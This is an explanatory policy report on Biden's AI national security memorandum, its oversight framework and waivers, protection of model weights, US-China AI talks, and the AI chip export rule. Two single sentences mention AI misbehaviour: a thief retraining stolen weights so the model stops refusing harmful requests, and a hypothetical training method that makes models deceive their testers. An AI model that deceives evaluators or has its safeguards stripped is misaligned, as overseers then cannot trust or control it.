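FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* pointed out that civilian agencies under the budget office's rules had to publish their inventories. If the office received a waiver for its watchlist tool, the published total would rise by one, but readers could not tell from it that the waiver concerned a watchlist.

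### Why critics wanted outside oversight

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, called AI in security agencies a "double black box" because the algorithms are hard to understand and the operations that use them are secret. She argued in Just Security that officials who work in secret should have to justify their decisions to people at some distance from them. The memorandum required several reports to the president or the National Security Adviser, but none to Congress.

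Deeks was right about the memorandum, but the framework gave Congress an indirect way to learn about waivers. It required privacy officers to include all waivers, with their scope, justification and evidence, in the reports that the 2007 law requires them to send to committees of Congress. Patel called this provision potentially important but was waiting to see what it produced. She wrote that such reports had often been "sanitized" and short on detail in the past, perhaps because agency leaders had vetted them.

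Patel had deeper doubts about the oversight offices themselves. She said the privacy and civil rights offices at the Department of Homeland Security had consistently failed to stop racial and religious profiling, the surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs, and intelligence reports on journalists, because they had weak powers and lacked support from leadership. The civil society letter had asked the White House to strengthen such offices. Patel suggested giving them some of the technical staff that agencies were hiring for AI. This would have cost little and helped the offices, because a privacy lawyer cannot easily challenge the watchlist tool's error rates without someone who can rerun the tests.

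Rosen objected most to the waivers. She wrote that it was a problem if intelligence agencies both ran the waiver process and graded "their own homework", and that whistleblower protection was hardly a substitute for a mandatory outside board. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union noted that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which already examines counterterrorism programmes. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) that the framework gave few details of what any public report had to contain.

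Toomey also objected that people harmed by a security agency's AI had no baseline right to learn of it or seek a remedy, unlike people covered by the budget office's rules. The framework's treatment of federal staff shows that the drafters had considered such rights. An agency that used AI to help decide whether an employee should lose access to classified information had to notify the employee, as far as the law allowed, and provide a way to appeal to a human where practicable. The framework did not require notice or a way to appeal when an agency used the same software to help put a visa applicant on a watchlist.

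The complaints procedures partly filled this gap, since privacy officers were supposed to consider whether their agency could "redress" complaints about AI. But an applicant who receives an unexplained refusal does not know that an AI tool was used. Lawsuits face the same obstacle, and the framework, like the memorandum, created no rights enforceable in court.

### The case for keeping oversight inside

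Defenders could argue that the framework improved on the situation before October 2024. Rosen herself described a patchwork of rules and procedures that differed between agencies, and called the new common processes a crucial first step. Patel credited the administration with addressing a subject that the European Union's AI Act did not cover. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House science official, thought the documents protected people much more strongly than the law required. Before the framework, the office in the example might have bought its watchlist tool without measuring the tool's error rates.

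Venkatasubramanian also considered it an advantage that the framework was easy to amend. That was true for technical safeguards, because a test designed for software that scores visa files may not suit an AI agent that searches databases by itself.

The need for secrecy is the strongest reason to limit outside scrutiny. If the office told a suspected terrorist that the tool had noticed a pattern in his phone calls, he could change phones. If it published the pattern, others could do the same. Toomey accepted that the content and timing of notice might depend on context.

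The framework let agencies withhold more than secrecy requires. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, published before the memorandum, proposed that agencies publish their general rules and legal analyses, release inventories after a declassification review, and report yearly figures on how AI affected people in the United States. The government already declassifies important opinions of its secret surveillance court and publishes yearly statistics on surveillance orders. A watchlist office could likewise disclose how many people its AI tool had flagged and how many flags analysts had rejected, without revealing what triggered the flags.

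The article also gave an example of how little existing disclosures can reveal. The FBI used AI to process and score tips from phone calls, electronic leads and social media posts, but its published privacy assessment of the system did not mention AI.

Deeks suggested that a group led by the National Security Council review high-impact operations, much as groups of agencies reportedly review targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. The reviewers would have clearances, so secrecy would be no objection. The group could not examine 10,000 flags a year, but it could examine the watchlist tool before launch and any waiver before it took effect. This would have corrected the worst feature of the waiver rule, which let an official grant a waiver without anyone else's consent.

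The executive branch would still have been judging itself. Trump's replacement memorandum also relies on officials to hold one another accountable. In his half of a 2026 article with Nguyen, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz argued that such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. Biden's memorandum depended on the same condition.

### What agencies did before June 2026

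Eight departments and offices had until 22 April 2025 to issue or update guidance for their own staff and to publish as much of it as they could. The clearest evidence that any of them did so comes from the intelligence community, where Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, signed ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office. The directive binds all 18 intelligence agencies and makes the framework's restrictions and safeguards the minimum for a common set of rules.

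Haines went beyond the framework in some respects. Agencies had to audit their AI periodically and enter every model in a central registry. They also had to report waivers within three days to a Chief AI Officer for the whole intelligence community, who would pass them to the privacy officer at Haines's headquarters. That officer worked outside the agency reporting the waiver but still inside the intelligence community.

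Haines also required agencies to tell recipients when AI had produced or "substantially influenced" the information they received, unless secrecy or operational needs prevented it. The framework's rule covered only reports based solely on AI. If the analyst who misjudged the Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 worked for an intelligence agency, the directive would probably have required a label on the report.

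After Trump revoked several of Biden's orders in January 2025, ODNI amended the directive to match but kept the references to NSM-25 and the framework. The rules therefore remained formally in effect under the new administration, though their text does not show whether agencies followed them.

The same office had published interim guidance in November 2024 on general-purpose AI models and personal data, a problem the memorandum had told agencies to address. According to *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), the guidance allowed agencies to buy a commercial model without treating its training data as information they had collected. But an agency that trained the model further on protected data about Americans had to follow its usual rules on searching, keeping and sharing such data.

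Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for a model, which learns patterns instead of storing records. Suppose the watchlist office trains its tool on the files of 500 Americans and later clears 50 of them. The office can delete those 50 files, but it cannot pick out and delete what the tool learned from them. Feldman expects cautious agencies to avoid the problem by buying commercial models they cannot inspect, which would make the framework's data checks harder.

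The guidance addressed a real danger, that models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. Feldman thinks this is increasingly manageable with technical measures, such as adding random noise during training so that the model does not memorise details about individuals. The office had promised to review the guidance every six months, but by mid-2026 it had not published a revision.

Other departments left less of a public record. The Department of Homeland Security issued its directive well before the deadline, and FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reported that it contained governance requirements as well as bans. The Department of Defense was still developing department-wide guidance on the safeguards when it issued its *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024). No public guidance of this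 kind is known from the Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Commerce or Energy departments.

The Pentagon also said it had no waivers to report, but it was referring to waivers under the budget office's rules, and the framework's safeguards were not yet due. The Pentagon kept an internal inventory of its AI, and a statute exempted it from publishing one.

No department has published a count of its waivers under the framework, although the framework was in force for more than 13 months after the April 2025 deadline. The framework set no date for the first count, so a department could have been late without clearly breaking the rule. In July 2026 the intelligence community's public page on AI, headed *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still listed Biden's framework and the interim guidance but no count. The inventories of high-impact uses are not public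 either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many waivers agencies granted, if any, or whether any agency rejected a tool because it failed a test.

Inspectors general, who work inside departments but whose independence is protected by law, provided a little more information. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had appointed a Chief AI Officer and issued guidance but needed to do more to govern AI responsibly, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. In December 2024, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI, which maintains the government's terrorism watchlist, was in the early stages of adopting AI. The bureau had published an AI policy, set up an ethics council and listed its uses of AI. The auditors were checking the FBI against requirements in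 the defence act for fiscal year 2023. Because those requirements are set by statute, Trump could not cancel them by memorandum, the way he cancelled the framework.

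## Provisions on adversaries: protecting American AI and dealing with China

The public text of the memorandum never names China. Biden wrote of "strategic competitors", "foreign states" and "foreign actors". But on the White House press call, one of his officials warned of "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China". In his speech the next day, Sullivan said American firms were competing with Chinese companies such as Huawei to supply digital services around the world. He also accused China of using AI to repress its own people, spread misinformation and undermine the security of the United States and its allies.

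Leaving out China's name is unlikely to have softened the message for Beijing, since Sullivan named China on the day of the release. But it did broaden the orders, because they applied to spies and investors from any country.

### Orders against theft and sabotage

In section 3.2 of the memorandum, Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American AI and use it for their own security goals. He said competitors had exploited American science through research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking.

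CSIS argued that it makes little sense for the United States to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models if China can steal them cheaply. It also pointed to a break-in at the chip designer Nvidia, reported in 2022, in which criminals took information about its graphics cards, source code, and the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees. A state's hackers, with more money and patience, could presumably steal at least as much.

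Biden first gave the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) 90 days, until 22 January 2025, to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies detect threats to AI developers and related industries, such as chip design and production. These priorities guide spy agencies on what to look for. Suppose an agency intercepts a foreign hacking group's messages, some about a fighter jet and some about an engineer at an AI company. If AI companies rank low, analysts may not read the messages about the engineer for weeks.

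Sullivan said the memorandum made threats to the AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority", which would bring more money and staff. The public text ordered only a review and recommendations, due two days after Trump took office. Biden may have raised the priority in the classified annex or in a separate decision, but the public text left that decision for later.

The second order gave ODNI and five departments 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to identify the "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. A node might be the only factory that makes a certain chip component. A foreign government could disrupt the factory by cutting off a raw material, or compromise it by bribing a technician to tamper with the product.

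The agencies then had to keep reducing these risks using only their existing legal powers. Some of the most likely nodes, such as Taiwan's advanced chip factories, are outside American jurisdiction. The US government can warn a factory's owner about a threat, but it cannot simply order the owner to improve security.

The memorandum was vaguest about help for private firms. Biden made it government policy to protect the AI of companies, universities and civil society, and to give them "appropriate" assistance "as necessary". Sullivan said officials would give developers timely information on hacking and espionage, but section 3.2 did not assign that job to any agency or set a deadline for it.

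A provision in section 3.3 came closer by requiring the Pentagon, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security to publish, where appropriate, unclassified guidance on known weaknesses in AI systems and threats to them. Public guidance helps companies fix common flaws, but a company whose employee is selling its secrets needs a private warning, and the government may have learned about the employee from a source it wants to protect.

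Biden set no security standards for AI companies, so a developer could keep its most valuable model on a poorly protected server without violating the memorandum. Section 3.2 also contained no specific order on insider threats, although Biden had named insiders as a danger and was trying to bring more foreign researchers into the industry. CSIS thought it far from clear that American AI companies as a whole were ready for a serious attack.

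Better counterintelligence also does nothing about models that companies publish for anyone to download. Paul Scharre of CNAS had said that Chinese developers were close behind because of such releases.

Biden did not require officials to publish the review or the list, so outsiders have little basis for judging either. In an April 2025 Sandia National Laboratories report, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman wrote that it was unclear whether the new administration would complete the memorandum's outstanding orders.

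### Why model weights are critical technical artifacts

Biden used the term "critical technical artifacts" for the information most worth stealing. He defined these as information, usually specific to one model or a family of models, that would substantially lower the cost to anyone other than the developer of recreating, attaining or using the model's capabilities. His definition includes the weights of a trained model under current methods.

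Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. The model uses them to calculate its answers, so someone who has the weights and knows how the model's parts fit together has the model. Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Suppose a company spends $500 million training a model with 500 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

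A thief who copies that drive avoids nearly all of the $500 million. The thief still needs powerful computers to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. The thief can also train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot switch the copy off.

Training data and code count as critical technical artifacts only "in some cases". This is sensible, because a thief who takes only the data and code must still pay for the training run. Biden added that future methods might depend on different artifacts, so the definition could still apply if developers start building models differently.

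Foreign governments can also obtain weights without stealing them. Biden warned about "gray-zone methods", such as rules that require a company to transfer technology or keep data inside a country. For example, a government might let an American company sell its AI service only if the company runs it on local servers, which would put the weights in a building that local officials can enter.

### Foreign investment

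Although Biden defined "critical technical artifacts" broadly, he used the term in only one order, which concerned foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, and some smaller investments, for risks to national security. Biden told it to consider, as appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to these artifacts or to private information about training techniques, better algorithms or advances in hardware.

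The longer list was useful because a company's know-how may be worth as much as any single model. For example, a foreign fund might want to buy 8% of an American AI start-up and send an observer to its board meetings. The fund would have no access to the model weights, but its observer might see slides explaining how the company had halved its training costs. A rival could then use that method for every model it built. If the committee had jurisdiction over the deal, its members would have a clear reason to ask what the observer could see, and could demand that the observer leave during technical discussions.

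Biden added AI secrets to the questions the committee's members should ask about a foreign investment. The government could already block such investments on security grounds, and an executive order of September 2022 had told the committee to take account of new kinds of risk. The R Street Institute therefore overstated what was new when it described the provision as "a regulatory mechanism to ban harmful transactions". The provision did not cover foreigners who got the same information without investing, for example by hiring a start-up's chief engineer.

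### The classified annex

In section 3.2, Biden ordered measures to protect American AI from adversaries. The public text contained very little on countering adversaries' own use of AI, although Executive Order 14110 had required the memorandum to address it. Biden put that subject in the classified annex, which he described in section 1 as covering "countering adversary use of AI" and other sensitive matters.

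Section 6 required the heads of seven departments and offices, including State, Defense, Commerce and ODNI, to report every year on how they had carried out their tasks, including those in the annex. So the annex contained orders as well as descriptions of threats, though section 6 does not show which of the seven had received any.

The annex may also have covered export controls. When a reporter on the press call asked about them, an official replied that the memorandum emphasised keeping the controls in place and adapting them to attempts at evasion. The official said they covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Section 3.2 does not mention export controls, so the official may have been describing the annex, which would fit Aram Gavoor's understanding of it. The administration made its next big change to the controls separately, in the chip export rule of January 2025.

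### From Geneva to Lima

The memorandum's only public instruction on talks with rivals is a clause in section 5, where Biden told the State Department to include "guidance on engaging with competitors" in its strategy for international AI norms. He did not order any meeting, name a subject for discussion or say what the United States should seek from talks.

Talks with China had already begun. Biden and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI risk and safety when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and experts from the two governments held the first official session in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan called it a "candid and constructive initial conversation". He argued that the United States should always be willing to discuss AI with China, to understand the risks and to correct misperceptions. For example, if one side's military tests an AI system that moves aircraft automatically, the other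 may mistake the test for preparations for an attack. Sullivan added that the talks did not lessen American concern about how China used AI.

Camp and Bachman judged the results modest. They thought the most significant came on 16 November 2024, three weeks after the memorandum, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) recorded that both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

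The statement resembles the framework's ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions, but it is narrower:

| | The framework | The Lima statement |
|---|---|---|
| Force | An order to US agencies | A political statement by two presidents |
| Where humans must stay involved | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | The decision itself |
| Decisions covered | Starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons | Using nuclear weapons |
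| Means of checking | Oversight inside US agencies | None stated |

A computer that launched missiles by itself after detecting an attack would violate both the framework's rule and the two leaders' agreement. An AI system that sent missile warnings straight to the president would violate only the framework's rule, because a human would still decide whether to launch. Camp and Bachman described the leaders as agreeing not to give AI control of "nuclear weapons systems", which is broader than the words the leaders used.

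The two governments also published different accounts of the meeting. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) presents them side by side. China's foreign ministry included the nuclear sentence but left out the American sentence about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". It also left out the American references to addressing AI's risks and improving its safety, and mentioned only international cooperation and "AI for good". The nuclear sentence is therefore the only specific limit on military AI that both governments put in writing.

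The memorandum probably deserves little credit for this. The United States had made its own nuclear pledge in 2022, and CSIS thought the subject had probably come up in Geneva, five months before Biden signed the memorandum. The framework may have helped a little, because it let Biden ask Xi to affirm a principle that American agencies had just been publicly ordered to follow.

### Chinese objections

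Xi's remarks in Lima are the closest thing to an official Chinese answer to the memorandum. The foreign ministry's account of them does not mention it, but Xi rejected several of the ideas behind it. He said that neither country should deprive the other of its right to develop in order to "maintain its leading status". He also warned against stretching the idea of national security and using it as a pretext to contain other countries. In Xi's terms, Biden had stretched the idea by treating an American lead in AI as a security interest.

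Xi added that "small yard, high fences" was no policy for a major country. The Biden administration used the phrase to describe its approach of guarding a small number of technologies very strictly. WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) treats the remark as a direct reference to American export controls. Xi also denied that there was any evidence of cyberattacks from China, while Biden raised deep concerns about Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure. The two governments therefore disagreed about whether the hacking that section 3.2 was meant to stop came from China.

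Chinese commentary from 2026 concerns Trump's policies, but it addresses the same combination of controls and talks. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected tighter controls to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls will slow China only for a time. A Fudan University article (2026), written after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

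### Whether racing and dialogue can go together

The memorandum contains several orders to protect America's lead in AI and one clause about talking to competitors. CSIS likewise concluded that most of it was about outcompeting China, although some provisions might support diplomacy. Brianna Rosen had objected that the administration's talk of winning would make cooperation harder, and Xi's complaints in Lima suggest that the policy did offend Beijing.

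Camp and Bachman worried more about incentives than language, citing fears that governments and companies in an AI arms race would cut corners on safety. The January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a powerful Chinese model, had increased the pressure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. China has little reason to accept limits now if it expects to catch up soon.

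Others think a rival is the most important country to talk to. McGuire himself thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former US officials argued safety talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That benefit does not depend on trust, though China would presumably try to learn the same things about the United States.

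The two aims are most compatible when a limit takes no advantage away from either side. Neither president gains from letting a computer start a nuclear war, so both could endorse human control over the use of nuclear weapons while competing in other areas. The aims conflict when safety requires either side to slow down or share secrets. Suppose American experts discover that a common training method makes models deceive their testers. Warning China could prevent an accident, but explaining the problem might reveal how American companies train their best models, information Biden wanted to keep from foreign investors. Officials needed a rule for separating safety information from trade secrets, but the public text did not provide one.

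Trump has since pursued both aims at once. He and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new AI talks, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first under Trump's administration. US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later the presidents agreed in Washington to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

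Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel between the two governments would let each alert the other to serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for an alert was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. But both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

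On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The talks went ahead despite the new controls, which supports Sullivan's view that a country can compete and talk at the same time.

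The agreements still have little substance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but that he also spoke only of "major" operations. The first version would cover a drone selecting and attacking a single truck, which few commanders would call a major operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither version appeared in any written statement after the meeting. The Lima sentence of 2024 is therefore still the firmer commitment.

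## Provisions on allies: building and sharing AI together

Biden wanted to keep American AI away from rivals but share some of it with allies. In section 4.1(h) of the memorandum, the White House called the country's network of allies and partners a significant advantage over competitors. It concluded that the government "must invest in and proactively enable" the joint development and use of AI with "select allies and partners".

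The memorandum gave no reasons for this premise, but the premise is easy to defend. Suppose the American and Norwegian navies both want software that recognises submarines in sonar recordings. Norway may have recordings from its own waters that the US Navy lacks, while American companies have stronger models and more computing power. If both navies use the same software, they can also compare results during a joint search. China has fewer such opportunities because its only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea.

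### The 150-day study

In section 4.1(i), Biden gave the Defense Department 150 days, until 23 March 2025, to evaluate whether such joint work was feasible. The department had to coordinate with the State Department and ODNI, and the evaluation had to include:

- A list of foreign states that might be suitable partners. Biden named none and set no criteria for choosing them.
- A list of forums for approaching them, singly or in groups. The Pentagon could raise the sonar project with Norway alone, for example, or with all of NATO.
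- Ideas for projects, covering both co-development, in which partners build a system together, and co-deployment, in which they use it together.
- Proposed ways to test jointly developed AI at the right level of secrecy. If the US Navy could not show its most secret recordings to Norwegian testers, the two navies would need a set of recordings that both could use.
- Existing programmes and agreements that could serve as a foundation. An obvious candidate was AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, which already covered AI.

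The part on testing addressed an obstacle, because allied officers have little reason to trust software that only Americans have checked. But the list left out questions that partners would have to settle before starting a project, such as who owns the finished system, who may retrain it, and what happens to it if one side withdraws. The Pentagon could add them but did not have to.

Biden wrote that the government "must" invest in joint work, but he ordered only a feasibility study. He did not require a pilot project or any action on the findings. Ashley Deeks, writing in Just Security, still counted the study among the memorandum's valuable requirements.

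The deadline fell two months after Trump took office. Biden did not require the Pentagon to publish the study, and the agencies' yearly progress reports went to the president. Officials could therefore finish the study or drop it without telling the public.

The public text of Trump's 2026 replacement memorandum omits the order. It instead requires the State Department to write a strategy for engaging allies and, where appropriate, sharing American intelligence findings about threatening foreign AI. A warning about a flaw in a Chinese model could be useful to Norway, but it would not give Norway a part in building American systems.

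### Barriers to sharing models

Biden also told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, without setting a deadline, to review their legal, privacy and other policies on AI and revise them where appropriate. The issues they had to consider included "barriers to sharing AI models and related insights with allies and partners".

Secrecy is probably the largest barrier, because models can reveal parts of their training data. If the US Navy trained a sonar model on secret recordings, giving Norway the model might also expose some of the recordings. The problem is worse if a third country supplied the recordings on condition that Washington not share them.

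The "related insights" are often easier to share. The US Navy could tell Norway that a type of model tends to mistake whales for submarines without handing over the model. However, Biden required new procedures for sharing information about risks in contractors' AI only within the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so an ally that had bought the same product might not hear about a fault. This gave close allies a practical reason to try to understand how the US government was carrying out the memorandum, as Deeks thought they should.

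### From Sullivan's preview to the chip rule

The memorandum did not say which allies were "select", but the administration ranked its partners in a related area in an export rule published three months later. Sullivan previewed the rule in his speech at the National Defense University as a "new global approach to AI diffusion" that would complement the memorandum. He wanted to "protect and promote", guarding the most advanced technology while helping other countries adopt AI.

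Sullivan said the approach would cover exports of the most advanced chips, access to somewhat less advanced computing power, partnerships between American AI companies and foreign countries, and security standards for those partnerships. He argued that China was building digital infrastructure that could enable surveillance and leave its customers open to coercion, so the United States had to offer something more attractive before countries committed to Chinese suppliers.

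The details came in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule published on 15 January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. The rule quoted the memorandum on the dangers of misused AI. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. It placed similar controls on the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

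| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful unpublished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Generally no licence needed if the buyer promised to follow the rules | No licence needed if the recipient met security standards |
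| Middle group | Most other countries, including Poland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a limit | Normally refused to local companies |
| Countries of concern | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes, plus Macau | Normally refused | Normally refused |

For each country in the middle group, the bureau set a basic limit of 790 million units of processing power for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, scores about 15,800 on this scale, so the limit equalled roughly 50,000 chips. A government could get its limit raised, up to double, by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), the list of countries that had done so was still empty on 24 January.

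Companies that passed a detailed security review could install more chips, and these did not count towards the national limit. By 2027 such a company could have the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country. The bureau chose these figures to keep the company's computing clusters there about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

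The rule also favoured the United States over its closest partners. An American company that wanted general permission to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power at home. It could place at most a quarter outside the United States and the 18 closest partners, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. A company with a million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put no more than 70,000 in Poland, which was not among the 18.

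### How the administration chose its closest partners

Alliance membership did not determine which group a country was in. The top group, for the closest partners, included Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States through Five Eyes. It also included Ireland, which was not in NATO, and Taiwan, which had no defence treaty with Washington. But 14 of the 17 European Union countries in the middle group belonged to NATO.

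To be in the top group, a country's government had to have measures to stop advanced technology from reaching the wrong hands, and local conditions had to encourage companies to use AI in ways that served common security interests. The concern about diversion was reasonable, given the reports the bureau cited that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. But these general criteria do not explain why Spain ranked above Portugal.

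The ranking is only a rough guide to which allies the Pentagon might have selected for joint work. The administration could trust Poland's army with a shared targeting tool and still worry that a Polish company would resell chips. But the rule shows that being an ally was not enough to qualify for the easiest access.

### European objections and the rescission

European officials objected as soon as the administration announced the rule. The European Commission, the EU's executive, argued in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's economic and security interest, and that the EU was "not a security risk".

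Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided the EU's single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The rule's wording supports their complaint. A German company that had bought chips under the exception needed American permission to pass them on to a company headquartered in Poland, even if the Polish company wanted to use them in Berlin.

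Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, warned that the limits could hurt Poland's digital technology plans, cause tension between EU members and strain cooperation with Washington.

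These objections matter because Sullivan had wanted to make American technology more attractive than China's. Some countries in the middle group might never have reached their limit, and the rule did not stop any of them from using American models over the internet. But a government planning a large data centre now had to consider whether Washington would let it expand, and whether a Chinese supplier would set fewer conditions.

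The Trump administration made a similar complaint when it dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The department told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

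In July Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, including chips, models and applications, to allies and partners, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). These exports still had to comply with export controls. The programme addressed the complaint about access, but a country that buys every part of its AI from American companies becomes more dependent on them.

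### Dear on equal and equitable access

Keith Dear, the former British defence adviser who expected allies to pay more for American AI than for the nuclear umbrella, had warned of this dependence in Just Security soon after the memorandum came out. He thought the American plan should leave allies both reassured and alarmed.

Dear noticed that Biden had promised "equitable access to AI's benefits", not equal access, and read this as a promise to allies. But in section 5 of the memorandum, the phrase described a goal for the whole world. Biden may have been thinking mainly of poorer countries, which Sullivan said did not want to "be left behind". The wording is therefore weak evidence of how the US meant to treat Britain.

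Dear's comparison with the F-35 fighter jet is more convincing, because it rests on how Washington has already treated allies. Britain helped build the aircraft as a "Tier 1" partner and gets more of the critical information about it than lower-tier partners, but less than the United States. Dear added that foreign buyers of American military equipment do not get the fully capable version that US forces use. His example suggests that even joint development, the closest cooperation the memorandum proposed, would not make partners equal.

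The White House had claimed that American leadership in AI benefits other countries too. This is compatible with Dear's argument, which was about relative power. Suppose the US Navy keeps its best sonar model and gives Norway one from the previous generation. Both navies benefit by finding more submarines, but Norway now relies on Washington for updates and is less able to refuse when Washington asks for something in return.

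American AI could make an ally more dependent on the United States than American fighter jets do. A country that has bought an F-35 has the aircraft on its own airfield, but if it uses an AI model on an American company's servers, the company can cut off access immediately. If the ally had the model's weights, it could run the model on its own computers, although the model would gradually fall behind newer ones. In his 2026 memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. An ally that relies on American AI has good reason to want similar protection against both the company and Washington.

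Dear's larger predictions depend on the United States gaining a decisive lead. He compared future negotiations with Washington to playing Go against AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that no human can beat. If several countries have models of similar quality, or companies keep releasing good ones for anyone to download, allies can change suppliers and Washington has less power over them.

But an ally can be dependent even without such a lead. The United States ranked Poland below Germany in January 2025 and dropped the ranking in May, and Poland had no vote on either decision. Writing for CNAS (2025) that July, Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between calling for American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. He reported that foreign governments were already anxious about relying on American cloud companies, and he thought partnerships that protected their sovereignty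 would work better than expecting outright dependence.

In a speech in London in April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, argued that the country needed more control and leverage over AI to protect its national security (Caithness Business, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, 2026). Joint development could give an ally some of that leverage if it contributes something the United States cannot easily replace. For example, Norway would have more leverage if the sonar model needed new Norwegian recordings every year than if the US Navy could copy the recordings once and continue alone.

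## The order to build an international governance strategy

The memorandum's orders on allies concerned a few selected partners, but in section 5 Biden addressed rules for AI that he hoped most of the world would adopt. The White House wrote in section 2 that America's success would depend on its technology and on its leadership in developing "effective global norms", meaning shared expectations about how governments and companies should behave, whether or not a law enforces them.

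### Weapons treaties and the internet as precedents

Biden noted that the United States had helped set up the regimes against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and had laid the foundations for governing the internet. He wrote that AI would likewise need new global norms and ways to coordinate, and that the United States had to stay active in creating them.

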